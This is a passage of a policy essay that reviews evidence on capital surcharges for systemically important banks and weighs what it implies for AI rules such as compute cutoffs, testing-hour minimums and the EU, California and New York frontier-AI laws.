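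### Why every extra point counts in this method

In the Federal Reserve's formula, each additional point of capital cuts the chance of failure by 37%, whatever the starting point. Even a small surcharge therefore has an effect, and the first points reduce the chance of failure the most. If a bank without a surcharge has a 1% chance of failing each year, a 2.5% surcharge lowers this to 0.32%, or to 0.10% if doubled and 0.03% if tripled. Poledna and colleagues, by contrast, found little effect at the specified level and a clear effect at two and three times that level.

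One reason for the difference is that Poledna and colleagues measured only the harm that follows a failure, which the Federal Reserve's formula takes as fixed. Unlike ordinary losses, losses from contagion can also come in large single amounts that a small increase in capital would not cover. Suppose a bank with $2 billion of equity has lent $3 billion to a bank that fails, and recovers nothing. It would need more than $1 billion of extra equity to survive, and a smaller increase would not save it. Across many banks and loans of different sizes, the benefit of extra capital should grow more gradually. But if the loans that matter most are much larger than the lenders' equity, as they may have been in the simulation, the first increases in capital could have almost no effect.

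The smooth effect in the Federal Reserve's method is also partly an assumption, because the Fed chose a type of curve on which every point of capital has the same proportional effect. Very few of the losses in its data were large enough to bring down a bank that already had a high surcharge, and data on 50 banks over 28 years cannot confirm that a bank would fail only once in 3,000 years. The method also assumes that the surcharge really adds to a bank's capital and that the bank does not respond by taking bigger risks.

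### Why surcharges may be too small

In *Are Basel's Capital Surcharges for Global Systemically Important Banks Too Small?*, Passmore and von Hafften (2017) used the expected-impact framework with a more demanding target: G-SIBs should have enough capital to survive a crisis like that of 2007–2009 without extraordinary public help. Their best estimate was that surcharges should be 2.25 to 5.25 percentage points higher, and higher still for banks that depend on short-term funding.

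They gave three reasons, and their figures for the lowest band of G-SIBs, where Basel's surcharge is 1%, show how much each one contributes:

- **Basel leaves out too many banks.** The score measures systemic importance imperfectly, so a bank just below 130 points may really belong on the list. Passmore and von Hafften used estimates of systemic importance from market prices to judge how large the errors are. They then lowered the reference score until they were 95% confident of catching every G-SIB, which took it down to 52. This adds 1.75 points to the surcharge in the lowest band.
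- **Basel underestimates the chance of failure.** Passmore and von Hafften estimated it from the losses of large banks between 2008 and 2013, which adds another 2 points.
- **Basel ignores short-term funding.** Lenders can refuse to renew such loans at the first sign of trouble. For a bank whose short-term funding exceeds 10% of its risk-weighted assets, this adds a further 3.5 points.

The total for a bank in the lowest band is 4.75%, or 8.25% if it relies on short-term funding. Passmore and von Hafften also calculated an optimistic estimate, which assumes the rest of Basel III will make failures rarer and less harmful, and a pessimistic one, which assumes it won't. The table gives their results for banks with little short-term funding.

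| Score | Basel III | Optimistic | Best estimate | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52–129 | None | None | 2.25% | 6.75% |
| 130–229 | 1% | 1% | 4.75% | 10% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 6.25% | 11.25% |
| 330–429 | 2% | 3.25% | 7% | 12.25% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 4% | 7.75% | 12.75% |

The lower end of the range of 225 to 525 basis points applies to banks that currently have no surcharge. For existing G-SIBs, the best estimate is an increase of at least 3.75 percentage points, which would bring their surcharges to between three and five times the Basel level. This is at least as high as the highest surcharges in the main simulation. The smallest G-SIBs would also face the largest proportional rise, whereas Poledna and colleagues multiplied every surcharge by the same number.

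Passmore and von Hafften's table does not quite support their claim that surcharges are too small whatever one believes about the other reforms. In the optimistic version, a bank in the lowest band with little short-term funding needs a surcharge of 1%, which is what Basel requires. More than half of today's G-SIBs are in that band.

Much of the gap between Passmore and von Hafften's figures and the Federal Reserve's comes from the loss data. The Federal Reserve used almost three decades of results, most of them from ordinary years. Passmore and von Hafften used six years that began with the worst financial crisis in generations. That suits their question of whether banks would survive another such crisis, but it overstates the chance that a bank will fail in a typical year. They acknowledge that a full assessment would have to consider how higher requirements affect lending and growth, which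 they did not do.

They estimate that the capital shortfall in 2015 was €175 billion or more, most of it at a very small number of G-SIBs with heavy short-term funding. This is less than the surcharges alone would suggest, because many banks already held more equity than the rules required. They warn that the shortfall would be much larger if banks felt they had to keep their existing cushions on top of the new requirement.

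Later work with the same framework shows how far the answer can move. In the journal version, which has the same title, Passmore and von Hafften (2019) raised their main estimate of the necessary increase to between 3 and 8.25 percentage points. They added that an analysis of Basel III as a whole might reach a different conclusion. Two years later Passmore and two colleagues proposed a formula that produces surcharges close to the present ones. Jiron, Passmore and Werman (2021), in *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*, used data on 351 large banks from 1990 to 2018, a statistical technique designed for rare and extreme losses, and a reference bank at 150 points:

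surcharge (%) = 8.5 × e^(0.1 + 0.0004 × (score − 150)) − 8.5

For a bank with 473 points, the 2021 calculation gives a surcharge of 2.2%, slightly below Basel's 2.5%. Jiron and colleagues left part of the formula to supervisors' judgement and presented the version that matches how cautious the current rules are, so the similar result does not show that Basel's level is right. They also point out that the Basel Committee never wrote down how capital affects the chance of failure, and that there are no data on G-SIB defaults because governments or other banks stepped in.

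### Simulations that switch the surcharge on and off

An independent simulation supports part of what Poledna and colleagues found. Popoyan, Napoletano and Roventini (2023), in *Systemically important banks*, modeled an economy with 25 banks that start out nearly equal in size and become unequal as customers and lenders form lasting relationships. The central bank sets interest rates, and the government rescues failed banks. The rest of Basel III is in force, including a limit on leverage, a requirement to hold assets that can be sold quickly, and an extra buffer that grows during credit booms. Popoyan and colleagues ran the model 150 times, for 60 simulated years each, ignored the first ten years of each run, and compared results with and without the surcharge at its specified level. They changed nothing else, so their comparison isolates the effect of the surcharge, unlike the comparison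 between Basel II and Basel III.

With a conventional interest-rate policy, economic crises (falls in output of more than 3%) were 16% less likely without the surcharge. When the central bank also raised rates in response to credit growth, the surcharge made practically no difference to their likelihood. Popoyan and colleagues describe the surcharge's effect as marginal and sometimes negative.

The evidence for actual harm is weak, however. Their table marks the 16% difference as statistically significant, but the figure printed beneath it is 0.17. If that is a t-statistic, as it is according to the table's note, it is far below the roughly 2 needed for significance. If it is a standard error, the difference is less than one standard error, which is also too small to be significant. The safest reading is that they found no clear effect on crises in either direction.

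Popoyan and colleagues blame the way banks are scored more than the size of the surcharge. In their model, a bank's score mostly follows its size, so a bank full of business loans can have the same score and surcharge as an equally large bank full of government bonds, although the first is much riskier. The surcharge made banks smaller but also reduced the supply of credit. When a systemically important bank failed, its extra capital was too small to cover the losses, and the government had to pay the rest. They take this as a reason to increase the surcharge, but they did not simulate a larger one, so their results don't show whether it would work.

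The two simulations also differ in how many banks the surcharge covered. In Poledna and colleagues' model, it probably applied to most banks. Popoyan and colleagues describe a bank as systemically important if its shares of the system in five categories add up to at least 1. Taken literally, this would cover at most five of the 25 banks at once, since each would need an average share of at least 20%. The specified surcharge had little effect in both models, so the weak result is probably not due to covering unusually many or unusually few banks.

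Gurgone and Iori (2021), in *Macroprudential Capital Buffers in Heterogeneous Banking Networks*, found a more favourable result with similar surcharges, of 1% to 3% of risk-weighted assets. They ran their model 500 times for each type of surcharge in banking systems where a few banks did most of the lending to firms, and again in systems where lending was spread more evenly. They counted a systemic crisis only if at least 10% of banks went bankrupt at once through contagion or forced sales, at least 25% were soon inactive, and output fell by at least 15%.

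Surcharges made such crises less frequent in every type of system, most clearly in the uneven ones. Output was slightly higher with surcharges than without them in uneven systems, and slightly lower in more even ones.

The best way to target surcharges also depended on the network. Gurgone and Iori compared a score based on balance-sheet figures such as size, similar to the one regulators use, with scores from DebtRank. In an uneven system, the balance-sheet score worked best because the largest banks were the most dangerous. In an even system, the banks' balance sheets were too similar for that score to distinguish the dangerous ones, and surcharges based on the DebtRank impact of each bank's failure worked better.

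This may explain some of the disagreement with Poledna and colleagues. The near-random lending network in the earlier version of their model is closer to Gurgone and Iori's even system than to their uneven one. Real banking is concentrated in a few very large institutions, so the uneven case may be the better guide. The models also differ in other ways. Many crises in Gurgone and Iori's economy begin when banks run short of cash and have to sell loans at falling prices. Surcharges limit how much the most systemic banks borrow from other banks, which leaves more cash for the rest. Gurgone and Iori also counted how often crises happened, which a surcharge can reduce by preventing the first failures.

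Their favourable result did not fully hold in one extension, where banks held a common asset and one bank's forced sale reduced the value of the others' holdings. Surcharges still helped in uneven systems, but in even ones they produced less stability than ordinary capital requirements did. Raising the surcharge in an even system could make it less stable.

### What has happened at real banks

Evidence from real banks is more encouraging about their safety, but it seldom separates the effect of the surcharge from that of other changes after the crisis. *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk* (Migueis and Peirce, 2025) cites two such findings in its review of earlier work. Goel, Lewrick and Mathur (2019) found that G-SIBs became less likely to get into distress after the surcharge was introduced, and Behn and Schramm (2021) found that banks took fewer risks once regulators had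 named them as G-SIBs. But those banks also came under closer supervision, and Basel III raised requirements for all banks in the same years. Another study in the review attributes a change in G-SIBs' behaviour mainly to the supervision.

The Financial Stability Board's 2021 evaluation of the too-big-to-fail reforms has the same limitation. It concluded that the reforms had made large banks more resilient, but it assessed surcharges together with loss-absorbing debt, closer supervision and plans for winding up failed banks.

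Migueis and Peirce came closer to isolating the surcharge's effect by using the edges of its bands. A bank with 225 points will see its surcharge rise by half a percentage point if it grows slightly, while a bank with 180 points can grow much more before that happens. If the surcharge restrains banks, those near an upper edge should grow more slowly. Migueis and Peirce tested this with data on 40 banks from 2013 to 2021.

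They found little sign of it. Banks near an upper edge increased their holdings of tradable securities by 18.7 percentage points less than other banks in one version of the analysis, but not significantly less in the other. Six of the 48 comparisons, which covered twelve indicators, the two edges of each band and both versions, were significant at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce about five. Growth in the overall score showed no relationship with closeness to an edge.

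Migueis and Peirce also looked at SRISK, an estimate of a bank's capital shortfall in a future crisis, and again found no effect. This result is weak evidence because the margin of error was so wide that SRISK could have grown about 60 percentage points more slowly at banks near an upper edge without the difference being statistically significant.

More importantly, their method tests only whether banks shrink to avoid a higher surcharge. The Federal Reserve lists that as a secondary purpose of the surcharge, after the main purpose of giving a G-SIB more capital so it can survive larger losses. A bank in the middle of a band might be much safer because of its surcharge, and comparing banks near and far from the edges would not show this.

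In *The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation*, Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira collected changes to bank rules in 21 countries between 1995 and 2025. They used a large language model to compare the changes in pairs and judge which was stricter, meaning that it constrained banks more, and which was more complex, meaning that it took more work to comply with. They then compared each country's SRISK after a change with an estimate of what it would have been without the change.

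Strict and complex changes reduced SRISK by about 25 log points (roughly 22%) over two years. Strict but simple changes also reduced it, though the effect faded within a year. Ellis and colleagues suggest that banks find ways around a simple rule more easily. If they are right, doubling a surcharge might help only temporarily unless other rules stop banks from avoiding it.

The data cover many tools besides the surcharge, including mortgage limits and liquidity rules, so the 22% figure doesn't measure how well a surcharge works by itself. SRISK is also an awkward way to judge capital rules because it measures missing capital. A rule that makes banks hold more capital tends to lower SRISK directly, whether or not failures have become less likely to spread.

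### How firm the case for larger surcharges is

The studies that isolate the surcharge are mostly simulations, and those that observe real banks mostly cannot isolate it.

| Study | Does it isolate the surcharge? | Surcharge levels compared |
|---|---|---|
| Poledna and colleagues | Only when comparing one surcharge level with another | One, two and three times Basel |
| Popoyan and colleagues | Yes | None and Basel |
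| Gurgone and Iori | Yes | None and 1–3% |
| Migueis and Peirce | Partly, through the incentive to shrink | Existing bands |
| Ellis and colleagues | No | Not applicable |

The claim that a surcharge must be well above the specified level has two parts. The first is that the specified level achieves little. In two simulations it does little to limit crises, but a third contradicts this, and the Federal Reserve's formula implies that even a small surcharge prevents many failures if it actually adds to a bank's capital. The second is that a much larger surcharge would achieve much more. Only the simulation by Poledna and colleagues tests this, and its gain came with a similar fall in lending between banks. Passmore and von Hafften base their support for larger surcharges on a calculation about individual banks, not on the observed effects of higher requirements.

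The strength of the case for higher surcharges depends largely on their aim. If the aim is to make a G-SIB no more dangerous than a bank at the 130-point cutoff, the Basel level is roughly enough. If the aim is for G-SIBs to survive another 2008 without a rescue, the best available estimate is three to five times the Basel level, with a wide margin of error. If the aim is to stop one failure from causing others, no study identifies a sufficient level, and changing which banks face the highest surcharges may achieve more than raising every surcharge.

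The banks' existing capital matters just as much. Suppose a G-SIB holds three percentage points more capital than required but would accept a buffer of one point. It would add capital only if its surcharge rose by more than two points. A regulator could therefore see no effect from a small increase and a clear effect from a large one, even if every point of capital that banks actually add makes them safer.

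## Applying the surcharge finding to AI rules

The surcharge simulation can easily be read as a warning to AI regulators that mild rules achieve nothing. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. At the level Basel specifies, the surcharge had almost no effect.
2. It had so little effect because it was too small.
3. AI rules have a setting that corresponds to the size of the surcharge.
4. That setting is now too weak.

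The evidence for the first premise is narrow. Poledna and colleagues simulated an artificial economy and measured only the damage after a bank fails. The two other simulations of such surcharges gave conflicting results on whether surcharges prevent crises. Nobody has established that Basel's real surcharge has so little effect.

### Whether size was the problem

Doubling and tripling the surcharge reduced losses, so size mattered. The type of requirement and the measure used to set it also mattered. The tax on interbank loans did better than a larger surcharge, and basing the surcharge on banks' debts to one another made the largest crises rarer at the same level of lending.

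An AI rule could fall short for any of these reasons. Suppose a law requires 500 hours of safety testing before release, and serious incidents continue. The testers may need 1,500 hours, but they may also be testing the wrong models or reporting problems to people who do nothing. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that researchers have built many tools for discovering dangerous abilities but far fewer arrangements for acting on the discoveries. If inaction is the problem, tripling the hours will produce more reports without improving safety.

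### What corresponds to the surcharge

Poledna and colleagues multiplied the surcharge percentages by two and three but kept the cutoff and the score bands the same. In an AI rule, the surcharge percentages correspond to the list of duties for a covered developer, and the cutoff corresponds to the compute cutoff. Since they didn't vary the cutoff, their results give no direct reason to raise or lower the EU's 10^25 FLOP.

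A regulator can double a 1% capital surcharge, but most AI duties, such as registering a model, don't come in amounts. Those that a regulator could double include hours of testing, the waiting time before a release, and the number of outside evaluators.

Many AI rules also have a different purpose from a capital surcharge. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) separates process rules, such as registering a model with the government, from substantive rules, such as a ban on deploying it in certain ways. It defends compute cutoffs for process rules because registration costs little and helps the government monitor the most advanced models. For substantive rules, it calls for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change. A capital surcharge is substantive because it limits how much a bank can lend. The finding that a small surcharge barely reduces losses is therefore relevant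 to limits on deployment, but much less relevant to a registration rule, which succeeds if the government learns what it needs to know.

*Frontier AI lab misalignment risk lessons from trading post*, by a former trader on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a literal capital requirement for AI labs. A lab would hold a reserve worth 1–3% of its revenue from selling model output if its models are narrow and formally verified, 5–10% if they are general and audited, and 20–35% or more if they are powerful and nobody can check their reasoning. A commenter objected that banks hold capital because they lend, which AI labs don't do. The trader conceded the point but replied that a financial cost is probably the only means policymakers have of putting pressure on labs.

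Unlike bank equity, the reserve couldn't absorb the losses that matter most, such as the harm from a model that helps someone build a weapon. But it could make risky models less profitable. A lab with $10 billion of such revenue would hold $2–3.5 billion in reserve for an uncheckable model and $0.5–1 billion for an audited one. The lab would still own the reserve, so if it chose the uncheckable model, it would lose only the return it could have earned on the extra $1–3 billion. If that return were 10% a year, the incentive to choose the safer model would be $100–300 million annually. Nobody has shown whether this would change a lab's plans.

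Other proposals borrow institutions from financial regulation but leave the size of any requirement open. An article in Lawfare describes several plans for an AI regulator like FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. US Representative Pramila Jayapal, in *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), wants to license AI companies partly on the model of national banks. The surcharge finding has little bearing on these plans until someone specifies how much a supervised company must do.

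Evidence from simulated banks can't show that current AI duties are too weak. In the simulations, Basel's surcharge was weak relative to the banks' equity and the loans between them, whereas the strength of an AI duty depends on what developers would do without it and the harm at stake. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as sharing common requirements, but determining whether those requirements change anyone's conduct would take evidence about developers.

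### Asking the same question about training compute

The study's lesson about the measure applies more easily to AI rules. Poledna and colleagues criticized Basel's score for identifying banks exposed to other banks' failures rather than banks whose own failure would do harm, although the criticism fits their simplified version of the score better than the real one. Regulators should check whether any measure they use tracks the harm a firm or model could do to others, or only something that tends to accompany that harm.

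Training compute measures what went into a model, and the AI Act infers systemic risk from it in two steps. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and it treats those capabilities as evidence of systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the second step can fail because a model could have such capabilities but pose no systemic risk, for example if its safeguards were nearly perfect. The paper therefore argues that the Act should be read as requiring proof of both the capabilities and the risk. The first step can also fail if a model trained with little compute is very capable or one trained with a lot is not.

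Two proposals would change the measure. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that compute alone is insufficient and would also consider how extensively an AI system operates without human involvement. Greg Jensen, who oversees investments at the hedge fund Bridgewater, would look at companies instead of models. He suggests treating any company that controls more than 5% of American or global computing power as systemically important, as 杨 reported in *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Like Basel's score, this is a share of a total, so fewer than 20 companies could exceed 5% of the world's computing power, however large the total became. Jensen's test would identify companies with a lot of power over the industry, including some that rent out chips and train no large models.

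### Mehta's version of Basel III for AI

Mehta gives the most detailed comparison between bank and AI rules. The proposal covers AI systems that labs use internally for research, testing and production. These are often more capable than anything on sale, and most existing law applies only when a product is released. It would start as a voluntary pilot and translate six parts of bank regulation:

| Bank regulation | AI version |
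|---|---|
| Capital based on risk-weighted assets | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier models |
| Surcharges for G-SIBs | Stricter duties for "systemically important AI institutions" |
| Extra capital during credit booms | Controls that tighten when AI capabilities advance quickly |
| Public disclosure | Published figures on compute, safety tests and incidents |
| Plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
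| Central banks' technical expertise | A government unit that can check labs' claims |

The tier of systemically important AI institutions is the direct counterpart of the surcharge. It would include labs whose capabilities, share of computing power or links to other systems would make their failure widely damaging. Mehta proposes that their duties increase with their overall footprint but doesn't say by how much, so this tier has no set level to double or triple.

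The rules for individual models do have numbers, which Mehta offers only as illustrations. They start from a measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR):

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's training compute. A is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where the most autonomous system in the industry scores 1. R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect, and the most widely deployed model scores 1.

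Mehta's example is an internal research assistant trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has many tools and a lasting memory but can't deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds other systems, so its reach is 0.15. Its ECAR is:

3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25

The evaluators aren't sure of either factor. Autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25, and the rule uses the upper figures, which give 6.4 × 10^25. The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so the model falls into it only because of the uncertainty. Mehta intends this as a penalty for secrecy and blames the lab's incomplete account of the model's tools. But the uncertainty about reach seems to matter more. Even if the lab proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the upper figure for reach would give 5.25 × 10^25 and keep the model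 in the strictest tier.

That tier requires at least 1,000 weighted hours of testing. Hours count for less when the tester is less independent or has less access to the model. In the example, the lab's own staff spent 1,200 hours, which count as 360. Outside contractors and a government institute bring the total to 588, still below the minimum. The model also scores 0.62 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the minimum of 0.75. The lab must therefore isolate the model further from the network, stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, add no users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

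ECAR is a closer measure of potential harm than compute alone, but scoring models relative to one another is a weakness. If a rival releases a more autonomous system, the research assistant's autonomy score and ECAR both fall, even though the assistant is as dangerous as before.

Mehta writes that the post-2008 reforms have addressed the gaps in bank regulation, but doesn't discuss the simulations in which the surcharge did little. An AI regulator who copied the G-SIB tier could also copy its faults, including a measure that picks out the wrong firms.

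### Acting on less evidence when harm can spread

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) instead compares AI to other complex systems, such as financial markets and epidemics, in which many parts interact and small failures can cascade. Its argument concerns how much evidence a regulator should need before acting, not how strict a requirement should be, and it doesn't rest on the surcharge study.

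They argue that when harm spreads, the cost of delay grows exponentially, while the cost of acting early usually grows linearly. Suppose a flaw in trading software would do $1 million of damage if the regulator acted at once, and the damage doubles with each week of delay. After ten weeks it is about $1 billion. Precautions that cost $5 million a week would have cost $50 million, so they are worthwhile if there is more than about a 5% chance that the flaw is real. After twenty weeks the damage is about $1 trillion and the precautions have cost $100 million, so a chance of about 0.01% is enough. If the damage grew by only $1 million a week, the precautions would never be worth their cost.

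Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators might tighten a safety standard when interim test results show a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final results. They add that the case for intervening can weaken with time, just as closing borders does little once a disease has spread.

The surcharge study gives reason for caution about one half of this argument. In its simulated economy, the harm from the precaution also cascaded, with larger surcharges leading to larger waves of bankruptcy among firms. Before relying on the argument, an AI regulator would have to check whether a restriction could cause harm that spreads in the same way, for instance by disabling a model that hospitals or power companies depend on.

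### Where banks and AI labs differ

A supervisor can check a bank's equity because a balance sheet has to balance. Mehta concedes that nothing similar constrains a lab's account of what its models can do, but notes that risk-weighted assets are estimates too. Banks chose assumptions that made theirs look small, so regulators set a floor under a bank's own figure at 72.5% of the standard one. Mehta would similarly have labs publish a standard score beside their own and let outsiders audit both. This should work for chips and testing hours, which an auditor can count, but autonomy and reach have no agreed unit. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviewed an OpenAI proposal for federal rules and found that most of what the regime would need, including measurement methods and organizations to carry out assessments, had yet to be built.

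AI regulators also have no accepted model of losses. The Federal Reserve could calculate a surcharge from 28 years of bank losses, but no such record of AI disasters exists. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) suggests that supervisors of AI in finance can instead imagine a system-wide failure, work backwards to the attack that would cause it, and test whether the safeguards hold. The European Central Bank ran a similar exercise in 2024 that assumed a cyberattack had already succeeded. Such a test can expose a weak safeguard, but it doesn't measure how likely the attack is, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether 2,000 hours of testing are worth twice the cost of 1,000. However, the Basel Committee also set its surcharges without writing down a loss model.

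The speed of AI development is a more practical obstacle. Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Migueis and Peirce studied the bank surcharge with data from 2013 to 2021. At fourfold a year, compute would grow about 65,000-fold over those eight years, and the models at the end would have little in common with those at the start. Mehta would base requirements on the past few weeks or quarters and tighten them at once if a model showed a dangerous ability. Rules could then respond quickly, but Mehta admits that supervisors would have little time to think.

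Central banks can lend to a failing bank, but no equivalent remedy exists once a harmful AI system has spread. Mehta takes this as a reason to prepare more thoroughly beforehand. The simulation is closer to AI than to real banking in this respect, because nobody rescues the simulated banks either.

The most important difference may be how failures spread. In the simulation, they spread from bank to bank through debts. The links Mehta lists between AI labs are mostly things the labs share, such as training data, cloud providers and software tools, and the proposed warning sign is the same trick defeating the safeguards of two labs. Those labs would fail together because they shared a flaw, not because one brought down the other. More testing at each lab might miss a flaw that everyone's tests overlook, whereas greater variety among models and tests would make such a flaw less widely shared.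 Increasing variety would be closer to the tax on interbank loans, which changed the connections between banks, than to a larger surcharge.

Mehta also considers the objection that ratios and tiers could give false assurance by making guesses look rigorous. Mehta replies that the numbers are a starting point for trials that could prove them wrong, which makes the design of those trials important.

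### What a comparable AI experiment would need

Mehta's minimum of 1,000 weighted testing hours is the closest thing in AI rules to a surcharge that can be doubled or tripled. An experiment could require 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 hours while leaving the cutoff fixed. Because labs already test their models, it would also need a version with no requirement, which Poledna and colleagues didn't report. If a lab would do 1,800 weighted hours voluntarily, a minimum of 1,000 wouldn't bind, but 2,000 would. The rule would then appear to work only when doubled, even if every extra hour of testing was useful.

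| | Bank simulation | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement that varies | One, two and three times Basel's surcharge | None, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 weighted hours of testing |
| Cutoff that stays fixed | 130 points | 10^25 FLOP, for example |
| Harm | Failed banks and their unpaid debts | Damage from incidents, and how many systems each one reaches |
| Cost | Less lending between banks | Delayed or cancelled models and the benefits lost with them |
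| Side effect | Bankruptcies among firms | Developers leaving the market or staying just below the cutoff |

Researchers should vary the cutoff in a separate set of runs, perhaps at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, while holding testing hours constant. If they changed both together, they could not tell which one mattered. To compare measures, they could base the rule on compute, then on autonomy, then on ECAR, and adjust each version until it cost developers the same, much as Poledna and colleagues held lending steady.

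*From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) outlines a simulator that could run such tests, with varied companies that adapt to each rule. It would track harm, innovation, market concentration, attempts to escape regulation, and "compliance theatre", in which companies comply only in appearance.

The experiment should also record what developers do separately from what the regulator can measure. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulated companies that learn by trial and error how close they can get to a legal limit. The share of real conduct close to the limit was 0.367 under a vague rule and 0.411 under a rule precise enough for a computer to apply. In the signal the regulator used for enforcement, the share rose from 0.281 to 0.403. A researcher who looked only at the signal would have overestimated the change in conduct almost threefold.

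The link between the requirement and the harm is the hardest part to supply. The bank simulation calculates it with simple arithmetic, but nobody has a similar formula for testing hours. Researchers could begin to estimate one by planting known flaws in models and counting how many testers find after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 hours. Mehta proposes staging emergencies, such as an insider trying to steal a model, to compare response times under the new system and current practice. Repeating those exercises with requirements of different strengths would show whether the benefit grows steadily or appears only beyond a certain level.

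## Which AI models and developers the cutoffs cover

To check a compute cutoff, a regulator can read exactly what the rule counts, estimate the training compute of real models, count how many exceed the cutoff, and then look for dangerous models that fall below it and harmless ones that exceed it.

The best-known rules use either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and the choice between them determines which companies can afford to train a model above the cutoff. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of each in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024). An H100, then Nvidia's latest AI chip, performs about 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 35 million hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, plus 50% for bugs and failed runs, that costs about $104 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million, which many more companies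 could pay. Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating more companies than it expected.

### The figures in the laws

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the text in force in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024), include the model's size and the quality and quantity of its training data. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users there. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the 10^25 figure.

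The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a much lower figure to help decide which models count as general-purpose. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a model meets the criterion if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The law firm Freshfields noted that the draft had proposed 10^22. The criterion is only indicative, so a versatile model trained with less compute might still qualify. A speech transcription system is too narrow to qualify even if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP.

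The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, explains that such a company itself becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and the original model poses systemic risk, it can use a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Few modifications use nearly that much compute. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) usually takes about 1% of the compute used in the first and largest training run, and the highest share they knew of for a large model was about 14%.

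California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Later training counts towards that total, as Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese news site, points out. The heaviest duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million.

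New York's RAISE Act originally used a different second test, based on training cost. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so developers should work from the amended text rather than the June version.

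| Rule | Cutoff | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| EU guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Model probably counts as general-purpose | Guidance since July 2025 |
| EU guidelines on modified models | More than a third of the original model's compute | Modifier probably becomes a provider | Guidance since July 2025 |
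| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties also need revenue above $500 million | Developer owes safety and disclosure duties | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute in the June 2025 bill | Developer owes safety and disclosure duties | Signed December 2025, with amendments agreed |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developer reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

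### The first cutoff and the models it reached

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required any company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about its current and planned training. The company also had to describe how it protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Owners of large computing clusters had a separate duty, whatever they used the clusters for. The order set a lower cutoff of 10^23 operations for biological models because of concern about small, specialized systems that the main cutoff would miss.

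No publicly known model was near the main cutoff of 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the cutoff. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, reached about half. The first model above the cutoff in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order. No company is known to have released a model above the cutoff during the almost fifteen months the order was in force.

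Companies may still have had to report, because the order also covered planned and unfinished training. Epoch AI assumes a large training run lasts 100 days, based partly on Grok-3, so xAI probably started training that model before the revocation. Other companies planning runs of that size would also have owed a notification. They would have notified the government privately, so a list of released models can't show how many notifications officials received or whether officials learned anything from them.

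A cutoff above every existing model makes sense for a rule meant to give early notice of the next generation. But the order ended just as that generation arrived, so its history is little evidence of whether 10^26 was the right number. The Biden administration used the same figure in January 2025 to define "controlled models" in export rules, which the Trump administration dropped before companies had to comply. California adopted the figure later that year.

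### Estimating one model's compute

For a language model, an outsider can estimate training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

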